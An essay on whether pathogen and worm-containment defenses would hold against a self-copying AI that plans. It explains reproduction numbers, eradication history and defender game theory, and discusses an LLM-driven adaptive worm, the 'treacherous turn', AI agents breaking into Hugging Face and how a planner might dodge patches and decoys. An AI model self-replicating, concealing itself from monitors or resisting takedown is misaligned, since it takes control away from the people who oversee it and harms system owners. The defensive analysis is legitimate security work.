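# Whether defenses that contain pathogens and computer worms would work against AI that plans

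## What the defenses are and what they assume

The main methods people have for stopping things that copy themselves are quarantine, vaccination, software patching, signature detection and biological control. Doctors and veterinarians developed quarantine and vaccination against viruses and bacteria. Engineers developed patching and signature detection against computer worms. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) defines these as programs that propagate themselves across a network by exploiting flaws in widely used services. Farmers and ecologists use biological control against insects, weeds and other pests, releasing a pest's natural enemy or sterile members of its own species to hold its numbers down.

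None of these viruses, worms and pests could reason about the people fighting them. An AI system that copied itself between computers might be able to, and it might foresee a countermeasure, hide before a search began, or switch to another way of spreading. Some people expect planning to defeat defenses built for mindless opponents. Others expect the outcome to depend on the same conditions that decide any epidemic, such as the number of vulnerable hosts and how quickly someone finds the infected ones. Still others point out that vaccines, drugs and antivirus software have faced adapting opponents for decades. All of these positions depend on what the old defenses need in order to work.

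### Four grades of adaptation

A *blind replicator* copies itself without representing or anticipating what anyone does to stop it. Viruses, classic computer worms and invasive species are examples. Blind replicators can still change. Replicators can be divided into four grades by how, if at all, information about a defense comes to affect the behavior of later copies.

A classic worm is a fixed replicator, meaning that every copy runs the same instructions until someone removes it. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found two errors in the code that the 2003 Slammer worm used to pick targets at random. Because of these errors, each copy could reach only a portion of the internet's addresses. Tens of thousands of copies ran with the errors, and none could correct them. A fixed worm may carry several ways of spreading, but its author chose them beforehand and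 the worm cannot add more.

A mutating virus changes by selection. Copying errors produce variants, and the variants that leave the most copies come to make up most of the population. The useful variant has to exist already, by accident, when the defense arrives, and the population shifts only because the other variants fail. Bacteria and viruses have evolved resistance to many drugs in this way. The pace varies a great deal. Isolates of variola virus, the cause of smallpox, have very similar genomes, and *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) attributes this partly to the accuracy of the enzyme that copies the virus's DNA.

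People can also supply the foresight from outside. They steer a worm by watching what defenders do and releasing new versions in response, as Conficker's developers did from 2008. The program on each infected machine still has no more foresight than Slammer. Its developers can plan ahead, but they need time to notice a countermeasure, think of an answer, write it and send it to the copies, and defenders can use that time.

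With *strategically adaptive AI*, the replicator itself has the foresight. The term means an AI system that models its defenders and chooses its actions based on what they are likely to do. It implies nothing about consciousness, since a chess program takes account of its opponent's replies in the same sense. Such a system could abandon a route (one way into a host, such as a software flaw or a weak password) before anyone had blocked it, without first losing copies there. Two of its copies could also act differently because the machines they are on differ.

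### The reproduction number and the immunity threshold

A *host* is an organism or machine in which a replicator can live and from which it can spread. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new hosts that each infected host infects. An outbreak grows if R stays above 1, and shrinks and ends if R stays below 1. R0 is the value of R when there are no defenses and no host is immune.

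Epidemiologists usually estimate R0 from three quantities, which Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, list as the rate of contact, the likelihood of infection per contact and the length of time for which a host stays contagious. In the simplest models they multiply:

R = contacts per unit of time × chance of transmission per contact × duration of infectiousness

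If an infected person meets 10 people a day, has a 5 percent chance of infecting each of them, and remains infectious for 10 days, then R0 is 10 × 0.05 × 10, or 5. Because the factors multiply, several mediocre defenses together can be as effective as one excellent defense. Cutting contacts by 40 percent, the chance of transmission by 40 percent, and the infectious period by half reduces R from 5 to 0.9, though none of the three measures alone would bring it below 1.

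Immunity enters by way of the contacts. Suppose that a fraction p of the population is immune, that immune people are scattered at random, and that everyone mixes at random. An infected person who would have infected R0 others now meets immune people in a fraction p of those encounters, so that

R = R0 × (1 − p)

The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, so 1 − p must be less than 1/R0, and the immune share p must be greater than the immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. For R0 = 5, the threshold is 80 percent. At that level, four of the five people whom each case would have infected are immune, so each case infects one other person on average. Herd immunity means that above this threshold the outbreak shrinks even though the rest of the population is not immune.

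Fine, Eames and Heymann, in *Herd Immunity*, trace this result to papers by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975, and devote much of their article to how it goes wrong. If a vaccine blocks transmission in only a fraction E of those who receive it, coverage has to reach (1 − 1/R0)/E. For R0 = 5 and a vaccine that works in 90 percent of people, that is about 89 percent. If the vaccine works in fewer than 80 percent, vaccinating everyone would not be enough.

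The threshold also assumes that people mix at random, and when they don't, the coverage needed to prevent outbreaks can be lower or higher than calculated. Fine and colleagues imagine a population with a high-risk group, in which each case infects five others in the same group, and a low-risk group, in which each case infects one. Vaccinating 80 percent of the high-risk group alone would in theory prevent outbreaks, with overall coverage far below 80 percent. But if unvaccinated people live close together or mix mostly with one another, the disease can spread among them even when the national average looks safe. Fine and colleagues therefore advise distrusting target thresholds and aiming to vaccinate everyone.

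Delamater and colleagues give two more cautions that matter for any comparison with computers. First, R0 describes a replicator in a particular setting, because contacts depend on how hosts live. One review found plausible values for measles ranging from 3.7 to 203.3. Second, R does not measure speed. It is the number of new cases per existing case, whether the next case comes within a day or after several months. Two replicators with the same R can therefore leave defenders with very different amounts of time.

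### How the five defenses work

Quarantine reduces contacts by keeping hosts that carry or may carry a replicator away from those that do not. Isolating the sick early also shortens the time in which they can infect others. In the example above, a patient isolated after two days instead of ten infects one other person on average instead of five. People can use quarantine without knowing much about the replicator. When rinderpest, or cattle plague, reached Britain from Europe in 1865, nobody knew what a virus was, but the authorities could close fairs and markets, stop the transport of cattle by rail and slaughter animals that had been near infected ones, as Pennington recounts in *Herd immunity* (2021). The plague still killed at least 420,000 cows, and some members of the Royal Commission on the outbreak objected that stopping the movement of cattle would interfere too much with trade.

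On a network, quarantine means disconnecting machines or filtering the traffic between them. Weaver and colleagues describe devices that detect scanning, the probing of many addresses in search of vulnerable machines, and then restrict the traffic. Because scanning looks so unlike normal use, these devices can hold back a whole family of worms, whichever flaw each one exploits. Quarantine assumes that defenders know which contacts spread the pathogen or worm and can tell in time which people or machines are carrying it. A worm that follows only the connections its host already uses does no scanning for these devices to detect, and its traffic may look ordinary at every machine.

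Vaccination lowers the chance of transmission per contact. It works in advance, so nobody has to find the infected first. To protect the unvaccinated, a vaccine must block infection or infectiousness. Fine and colleagues stress that a vaccine that prevented only illness would give them no protection. Vaccination also assumes that the immune system will recognize later versions of the pathogen, because a vaccine trains it on one version and protects only as long as later ones look enough like it.

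A software patch also reduces the chance of transmission. It removes the flaw through which a worm enters, so the worm can't infect a patched machine by that route. Owners can patch quickly when they have a reason to. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) inferred from the slower pace of Code Red's second outbreak in 2001 that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in 11 days.

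A patch closes one route, so relying on it means assuming that the replicator will not use another. Early in an outbreak, the contributions of separate routes to R roughly add up. If a worm has a single route worth an R of 5, patching more than 80 percent of the machines at random stops it. If it also has a second route worth an R of 2, it keeps spreading even after every owner has installed the patch. Nimda, a worm that appeared in September 2001, did no planning, but its author had given it at least five methods of spreading, including email and shared folders. Staniford and colleagues report that it spread extensively behind firewalls and persisted on the internet for months.

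A signature is a fixed feature, typically a stretch of code, that identifies a known replicator. Mail servers and firewalls use signatures to block copies in transit, which lowers the chance of transmission. Antivirus scanners use them to find infected machines, which shortens the duration of infectiousness. The method assumes that someone has already caught a copy and that the next copy will share the feature. The delay between the first copy and the first signature helped Nimda spread. Many firewalls let email pass and relied on mail servers to remove anything harmful, but signature filters did not work in the first minutes to hours of an outbreak. Later copies may also lack the feature. In 2003, Weaver and colleagues already expected that toolkits for building worms would include code to disguise or encrypt the worms.

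Biocontrol reduces whichever factor the released organism can affect. A predator or parasite shortens each pest's life and so its time to breed. Sterile males lower the chance that a mating produces young. American entomologists used them from the 1950s against the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle. A female screwworm normally mates once, so mating with a sterile male uses up her only chance to reproduce. The method works only if females don't distinguish sterile males from fertile ones. Programmers tried something similar with CRClean, which Weaver and colleagues classify as an "anti-worm". It was written to wait for an infected machine to probe it, then counterattack, delete the worm there and install itself in its place. CRClean was never released, but it would have had the same difficulty as any released predator or parasite, which is that the remedy also reproduces.

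All of these methods need someone to watch, and a blind replicator does not react to being watched. Health workers can compare case counts between districts because the virus does not lie low where the clinics are better. An engineer can run a captured worm on an isolated machine and expect the copies outside to behave in the same way. (Some malware does go quiet on an analyst's test machine, but only because a person wrote that check into it beforehand.)

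### Smallpox and rinderpest

Smallpox is one of two infectious diseases that people have eradicated. Its severe form killed about 30 percent of those who caught it. The World Health Assembly resolved in 1959 to eradicate the disease, but progress was slow, and an intensified programme began in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

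At first the programme aimed to vaccinate enough people to reach the threshold. Estimates for smallpox put the required immunity at 70 to 80 percent, which corresponds to an R0 between about 3.3 and 5, and before 1967 the WHO defined success as vaccinating 80 percent of a population within four to five years. India had reached that goal by 1973, but it recorded 88,114 cases that year. Pennington relates the failure to crowding, since transmission continued mainly where population density was high. This fits the formula, because more contacts raise R0 and therefore the threshold. Fine and colleagues add that vaccinators often reached the same people repeatedly and missed others every time.

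The WHO therefore turned to surveillance and containment. Teams looked for cases, isolated the patients, and traced, vaccinated and quarantined their contacts, which put a ring of immunity around each outbreak. In India, reports from clinics came in too late, so 130,000 health workers periodically searched whole states, eventually visiting every house within 10 days. The first searches found tens or hundreds of cases where officials had reported none. India found its last case just over 18 months after the first search. In Indonesia, a worker could map outbreaks across a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asking who had it.

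Pennington concludes that surveillance, not herd immunity, ended smallpox. In Henderson and Klepac (2013), *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, D. A. Henderson, who led the programme, considered a heat-stable vaccine of reliable strength even more critical than surveillance. In 1967 perhaps 80 percent or more of the vaccines intended for the programme were seriously substandard; by 1973 all met the requirements. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox once they had good vaccine, before they could set up surveillance and containment. The two accounts are compatible, because good vaccine lowered R everywhere, in some countries to below 1, and surveillance and containment eliminated the disease where R stayed above 1.

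Meyer and colleagues list several features that made smallpox easier to contain. The virus had no animal host and could not persist silently in the body, and its rash made cases easy to recognize. One dose of vaccine protected for a long time, and a visible sore showed whether the vaccination had worked. Henderson added that every infection caused symptoms. Health workers carried pictures of the rash, and the virus could not respond by changing it. The only concealment came from people, such as officials in Somalia who refused to report cases until they had become epidemics.

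Rinderpest, a relative of measles, was the second disease to be eradicated. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared the world free of it in 2011, ten years after the last confirmed outbreak, according to Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (2022). A single dose of the vaccine gave lifelong immunity against all variants of the virus, and one form of the vaccine kept for 30 days without refrigeration. *Eradicating the Scourge of Peste Des Petits Ruminants from the World*, a paper on a related disease of sheep and goats, lists factors that favored both eradications, including a short infectious period, no carrier state, spread only by close contact and no important wildlife reservoir.

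Eradicating rinderpest, which Pennington calls the only disease that herd immunity has driven to extinction, took more than mass vaccination. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination*, which takes rinderpest as a model for rabies campaigns, reports that annual mass vaccination worked in most countries but not in Ethiopia, Uganda or Sudan, where herds moved about and governments had little money. Those countries eliminated the disease within a few years by concentrating on the communities they knew to be infected. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants* reports that India's mass vaccination only ever covered 40 to 50 percent of the animals. So in the most difficult territories, people ended rinderpest, like smallpox, by searching for cases, and the search for rinderpest succeeded because an infected cow was easy to recognize.

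### Failures against replicators with no foresight

By Henderson's count in 2013, the world had launched seven global programmes to eradicate a human disease, and only the one against smallpox had succeeded. The programmes against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed, the malaria campaign after spending more than $2.5 billion, and those against polio and guinea worm were still running years past their deadlines. Poliovirus is hard to detect even though it doesn't try to hide. Most infections cause no recognizable illness, confirming a case takes a laboratory, and in Sudan the wild virus once circulated for up to five years undetected by surveillance.

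The Slammer worm got past the digital defenses because it spread so fast. It began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the public learned of the flaw, but many owners had not installed the patch. Within 10 minutes the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 and probably considerably more. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic knocked out networks, cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call center, and forced airlines to cancel flights.

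The Slammer worm was about as simple as a worm can be. It was 376 bytes long and sent itself to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues put its early doubling time at 8.5 seconds in their first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). A rough calculation shows how fast defenders would have had to respond. An infected machine probed about 4,000 addresses per second on average in the early phase. The internet then had some 4.3 billion possible addresses and 75,000 vulnerable machines, so about one probe in 57,000 found a victim, and each copy infected a new machine roughly every 14 seconds. To bring R below 1 by cleaning up alone, defenders would have had to disconnect each infected machine within those 14 seconds. If they took an hour, R in the opening phase was about 250, and by the threshold formula owners would have had to patch 99.6 percent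 of the machines that were still vulnerable that morning.

The defenders responded well by human standards. Within an hour many sites were filtering the worm's traffic, and Moore and colleagues describe the conditions for filtering as ideal. Slammer had a clear signature, existing equipment could block it, and it used a channel that hardly anyone needed for critical communication, so the filters did little harm to legitimate traffic. Yet they relieved only the congestion and saved almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly everything it could. Slammer's routes did not change, it was easy to recognize, and it did not react to being watched. All the assumptions held, but the defense still failed because defenders had too little time, a factor that R leaves out. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defenses could limit the spread of such worms.

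A defense can also become a threat itself. The oral polio vaccine contains live virus, which in rare cases regains the ability to cause disease and spreads. One outbreak of vaccine-derived polio in Nigeria reached 278 confirmed cases between 2005 and 2009. The best-known case in biological pest control is the cane toad, which is large and poisonous. In 1935 sugar researchers in Queensland, Australia, imported about a hundred cane toads, bred them and released the young to eat the beetles whose grubs were destroying sugarcane roots. The adult beetles spend much of their time high on the plants, out of the toads' reach, so the toads had little effect on them and ate many other things instead.

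The factors of R explain the toad's success in Australia. A female lays thousands of eggs at a time, and many of the parasites and predators that shorten toads' lives in Central and South America did not come with them. Native predators that tried to eat the toads often died of the poison. The toads have since spread across northern Australia into Western Australia, despite traps, fences and volunteers who collect them by hand. They can learn a little about what is good to eat, but they don't understand that people are trying to contain them.

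## The case that planning defeats them

Some people argue that a replicator able to understand that people were trying to contain it would get past quarantine, vaccines, patches, signatures and biocontrol alike. They rarely spell the argument out. A strong version goes as follows, with "planner" as shorthand for strategically adaptive AI:

1. Each defense relies on something that the replicator needs in order to spread and that stays fixed while the defense acts, such as a route, a signature or a pattern of contacts.
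2. A blind replicator cannot change that thing in response to the defense. At most, selection changes it after many copies have failed.
3. A planner can foresee the defense and make the change before the defense takes effect.
4. The defenses had their successes against blind replicators.

Therefore those successes are no evidence that the defenses would work against planners.

Premise 2 follows almost directly from the meaning of "blind". Premise 4 is true of smallpox, rinderpest and the simpler worms, but less clearly true of a steered worm such as Conficker. The main doubts are whether premises 1 and 3 are true and whether the conclusion follows.

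### What the defenses hold fixed

Premise 1 blurs the difference between what a replicator uses and what it needs. A worm may use a flaw in database software, but it only needs some way into the next machine. A defender who relies on a patch, a signature or a vaccine assumes that the replicator won't find a substitute for what it uses now, but a replicator that plans can search for one.

Quarantine is only partly vulnerable to planning. Defenders have to know which machines to cut off, and a planner might mislead them about that. But once they have disconnected a machine, the copy of the AI on it can't spread across the network, whatever it knows or intends.

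The best evidence for the planning view is a prototype worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model devises a separate attack for each machine. Guan and colleagues tested it on a "flat" network, one without internal barriers, which they call a worst case on their project's web page. But they expect even basic segmentation, which limits the machines that any one machine can reach, to limit the worm substantially. Premise 1 therefore holds for defenses that remove one means among several, but not for defenses that remove something with no substitute.

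### Whether a planner can act first

To do what premise 3 claims, a planner must predict the defense, have an alternative and switch to it in time. Prediction may be the easiest, because defenders announce much of what they do. Software companies publish patches and governments publicize vaccination campaigns. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, point out that if a country vaccinates its people against smallpox, terrorists may choose another weapon, perhaps anthrax. The terrorists would need no secret information for this.

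They would, however, need anthrax. Whether an AI system would have an alternative depends on its skill and on the machines around it, and the prototype worm does provide evidence on this. Guan and colleagues describe traditional worms as running on "encoded logic", attacks that a programmer wrote for particular flaws. Their worm runs on "generated logic", which the model works out after examining the target. It copied itself to an average of about 62 percent of a 33-machine test network. When an approach fails, the model can revise it using what it has seen on that machine.

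The worm adapts far more quickly than selection does, because a failure uses up only one attempt, whereas a virus variant that fails leaves no descendants. But the worm is still reacting to failure. Guan and colleagues gave it no instructions or tools for hiding, and their results concern its ability to find alternatives, not to predict what defenders will do next.

### Defending against chance and against choice

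Security economists have formalized the claim that planners call for different defenses. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) models a defender with a limited budget to protect several sites, where the benefit of protection rises in a straight line with spending. The defender does best to concentrate the money where it reduces expected damage most if the danger comes from chance, as with an earthquake, but to spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites if an opponent picks the target. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the budget proportionally.

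Suppose that attacks come by three routes, chosen at random with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the defender can close only one. Closing the first route stops 70 percent of these random attacks, but it stops none by an attacker who sees that the route is closed and takes another.

The defender can do better against this attacker by closing one route at random and keeping the choice secret. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of closing each route. They add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 1/3. An attacker who knows the probabilities, but not which route the defender closed, will take the route least likely to be closed. The defender therefore does best by making all three probabilities equal, which stops a third of attacks.

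That guarantee has a price, because random closure also stops only a third of blind attacks, down from 70 percent. If a fraction s of attacks comes from planners and the rest are blind, closing the first route openly stops 0.7 × (1 − s) of the total. Random closure does better when

0.7 × (1 − s) < 1/3

which means when s is more than about 0.52. A defender who expects mostly blind attacks should go on closing the busiest route, even knowing that some attackers will walk around it.

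Self-copying makes the defender's task harder than it is in the example. A worm makes many attempts, and if its copies share what they learn, they can tell from the first few failures which route is closed. To preserve the one-third guarantee, the defender would have to keep changing which route is closed. Inspections can move from place to place, but rotating patches makes little sense because it would mean reopening old flaws. Patches do accumulate, and each closed route helps against blind attacks in proportion to its share of the traffic. But if a planner can switch routes freely, closing them doesn't help until the last one is closed.

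### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about the same problem in the 2000s. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by the risk they posed as terrorist weapons. The assessment used probabilistic risk assessment, a method developed for failures in engineered systems. Experts estimated the probability of each step in a chain of events, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen, and the model multiplied the estimates.

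The department asked for an independent review of its assessment. The National Research Council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was harsh and identified problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the assessment modeled terrorist behavior. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), who had all served on the reviewing committee, explained in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures. If experts had used the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to planes as the weapons. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. But the attackers looked for a combination that would work rather than picking a target and weapon at random.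 The committee proposed three alternative kinds of model, all of which calculate the attacker's best action from its goals instead of requiring analysts to supply a probability for that action.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that this formula leaves out correlations between its factors, which are likely when the attacker is intelligent. Threat is the probability of an attack, and attackers prefer vulnerable targets, so protecting one target can raise the threat to another. Cox recommended models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense before choosing one.

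Ezell and colleagues defended the method, seeing no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of a terrorist attack from current knowledge and estimating that of a natural disaster. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with a series of small counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker has read it. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender may have prepared for, and the bottom two, which would probably fail, and carries out the third.

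Another counterexample works even if the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has 60 percent, and a successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, reducing them to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, standard analysis recommends preparing for B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

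- preparing for B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- preparing lightly for both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

So the defender should spread the effort, as in the model by Golany and colleagues. The gain is only about 7 percent, and Brown and Cox show when it disappears. If the attacker's research could only move its estimate for B to 40 or 80 percent, and for A to 25 or 35 percent, B would still be the better plan in every case, and the defender should prepare for B alone. The attacker's foresight changes the best defense only where it can change the attacker's choice. An AI system with a single workable route gains little by foreseeing that someone will close it, though it might act sooner.

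Even with the same virus, the best defense can depend on whether somebody chose to release it. Keohane and Zeckhauser cite a 2002 study in which Kaplan, Craft and Wein found that mass vaccination immediately after a smallpox attack would probably lead to far fewer deaths than vaccinating in rings around known cases, the method health workers had used in natural outbreaks.

### Measuring R under one policy and using it under another

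Economics also supports the step from the premises to the conclusion. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized predicting the effects of a new policy from relationships measured under an old one, because those relationships depend on people's decisions, which in turn depend on the policy. Unemployment, for instance, had often been lower when inflation was higher. But a government that raised inflation on purpose couldn't rely on the same drop in unemployment, because firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and set prices and wages accordingly.

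The reproduction number has the same problem if the replicator makes decisions. Suppose that R is 3 without any defense and that a worm's attempts divide among the three routes as before, so that the routes contribute 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to R. Closing the first leaves 0.9, and an outbreak of a blind worm dies out. But a planner chose its shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while all three routes were open, and it can redirect its attempts when one closes. If its attempts then succeed as often as before, R is still 3. If they succeed half as often, R is 1.5. The defense stops the outbreak only if they succeed less than a third as often.

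The immunity threshold is vulnerable too. The formula R = R0 × (1 − p) holds because a blind replicator wastes a fraction p of its attempts on immune hosts. With an R0 of 5 and 80 percent of machines patched, R is 1. A planner that could recognize patched machines in advance would waste no attempts on them, and R would start near 5 and fall only as unpatched machines ran out. The planner gains less the longer checking takes, and it gains nothing over a blind worm if checking a machine takes as long as attacking it.

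R, the average number of new infections each infection causes, already depends on people's behavior, which changes during an epidemic. A replicator that plans can change its own behavior as well. Its R may also fall below the measured value if it decides to spread less to avoid detection.

Old measurements still have some value. Economists who accepted Lucas's criticism tried to base predictions on things a policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. For self-copying AI, the equivalents would include the number of machines that can run it and the connections between them. Experience with blind replicators still provides some evidence about those. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong as stated, because past success is weak evidence about defenses that rely on the replicator's behavior but better evidence about defenses that rely on its surroundings.

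### Strategic concealment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system whose goals conflict with those of its makers has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they could restrict it or shut it down if it misbehaved. That reason disappears once it is strong enough that they cannot stop it. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn". Good behavior under confinement would therefore not show that a system is safe. An engineer who runs a captured planner on an isolated machine may learn only how it behaves while being studied.

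Brown and Cox describe the same patience with a rule that the attacker strikes only on days when its chance of success is at least p. With a higher p, the attacker waits longer and each attack is more likely to succeed. A defender who judges the danger by the number of past attacks will therefore worry least about the most patient attacker.

The argument assumes that the system can tell when someone is watching and never makes a mistake. A replicator also can't spread while it waits and behaves perfectly, and how long it can keep waiting depends on how often defenders look.

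### Who holds the view now

Recent claims about self-copying AI vary considerably in strength, and Guan and colleagues make a fairly limited one. They write that patching was enough to interrupt earlier worms because each exploited a fixed set of flaws, but that it would not stop their prototype worm. This overstates how well patching worked, since Nimda persisted for months and Slammer finished spreading before most owners could act. On the project's page they add that there is "no single defence" against such a worm. This does not rule out a combination of defenses, and they recommend faster patching, segmentation and monitoring for the traces that the prototype leaves.

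Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, goes much further. In September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly in response to a July incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the main passage. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more advanced swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked machines under common control). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

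*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security specialists disagree about this. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought that swarms could already do many billions in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because the internet combines so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel complained that Amodei had not shown how the concept would become reality. His objection is fair, because the quoted passage extrapolates from a single incident in which OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers for a test.

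In October, Anthropic described an AI replicator that could spread quickly, resist attempts to take it down and break into data centers to grow faster, according to the Cyprus Mail. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports the further claim that such a system, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices. The stronger models replicated from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed, but Anthropic expected such systems to replicate slowly. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown, neither zero nor guaranteed.

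Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI safety group Palisade Research, told The Guardian that a rogue AI would soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of machines. Futurism quoted him in its report on a Palisade experiment in which researchers instructed models to break into other machines on a test network and copy themselves there. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and doubted that the models would do as well on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

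Ladish's reason has little to do with planning. Slammer could not plan, but it was on at least 75,000 machines and had no central switch either. Any replicator is hard to remove once there are many copies of it. Two of the claimed abilities do depend on planning. There is now experimental evidence for the first, handling unfamiliar machines, but much weaker evidence for the second, resisting a takedown.

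### Deception, deterrence and mistakes

Planning also creates weaknesses, because a planner acts on beliefs about its surroundings and defenders can make those beliefs false. They can set up decoy machines that look valuable and report any intruder, or leave fake passwords that raise an alarm when used. Decoys catch blind worms too, but they don't make blind worms cautious. A planner that wants to stay hidden has to consider whether each new machine is a trap. If 5 percent of machines are decoys and it can't tell which, its chance of entering 20 machines without touching a decoy is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. It can accept that risk, take time to check machines before entering, or avoid some machines that are actually safe. Checking and avoiding machines slow its spread even where there are no decoys.

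Deterrence works on planners for a similar reason. Brown and Cox note that it plays no role in the analysis of engineering failures but is important in security, and that revealing credible information about countermeasures can reduce a threat from people while it does nothing about random faults. In the three-route example, an attacker facing secret random closure has a two-thirds chance of getting through and a one-third chance of failing. If success is worth G to it and failure exposes it to a loss L, the attempt is worthwhile only when

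(2/3) × G > (1/3) × L

so a loss more than twice as large as the gain should put it off. A virus would make the attempt regardless.

It is less clear what an AI replicator would have to lose. Keohane and Zeckhauser argue that the threat of retaliation fails against terrorists because defenders often can't find them, and because they own little they value for its own sake. Losing one copy might matter just as little to a system with thousands. Amodei describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". If so, threatening single copies would achieve nothing, and defenders would need to make failure harm the whole group, for instance by using one captured copy to find the others. Defenders would also have to decide how much to reveal, because they can deter a planner only by letting it know that failure is likely and damaging, but a decoy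 works only as long as the planner can't identify it.

Being able to research all its options does not always make an attacker less dangerous. Brown and Cox suggest that it may, because the attacker will call off attacks that it can see would fail. But in their example of plans A and B, the chance of a successful attack is 72 percent whether the attacker can research both plans or only B. Researching both only helps it avoid failed attempts. That makes a network harder to defend, because failed attempts often reveal an intruder.

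Finally, planners make mistakes that simpler replicators can't make. According to Guan and colleagues, typical errors of small language models that can run on a single graphics processor include retrying failed attacks, forgetting passwords they found earlier, and losing track of which machine they are connected to. The software they built around their model compensated for much of this, and better models will presumably make fewer of these errors. Errors of judgment may be harder to eliminate, because they come from having too little information about an opponent who is trying to mislead. A planner might abandon a route that nobody was about to close, or trust one that defenders had left open on purpose. If all its copies run the same model, they may well fall for the same trick, unless the first to be caught can warn the rest.

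## The case that the conditions for spread still decide

Even a planner that made no mistakes would have to get its copies into new machines faster than defenders removed them from old ones. With R below 1, the copies would die out as surely as a virus does. If 1,000 machines were infected and R were 0.5, the next generation would be 500 machines, the one after that would be 250, and after ten generations about one would be left.

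People who think the conditions for spread still decide the outcome also argue that defenders can lower R without knowing what the replicator plans. For example, an owner who switches off an unused service lowers R for every attacker that could have used it to get in, including attackers nobody has thought of.

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, almost by definition. But defenders may not be able to keep R there because, as Lucas's criticism implies, a planner may change its behavior after they act and raise R again. The best answer is to look for limits that hold whatever the replicator does. For example, a worm inside a closed group of ten machines can infect at most ten, however clever it is. Such limits are hard to find for a network that people also want to use. Between 2001 and 2005, several researchers worked out what these limits would require.

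### Code Red and the logistic model

In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Staniford and colleagues described its spread with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists had long used. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let K be the number of machines that each infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. Later, a share *a* of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it infects only K(1 − a) new ones per hour. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

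da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

and the solution is

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where t is the time in hours and T is the moment at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. The curve is S-shaped. It rises exponentially at first and flattens as the worm runs out of machines to infect.

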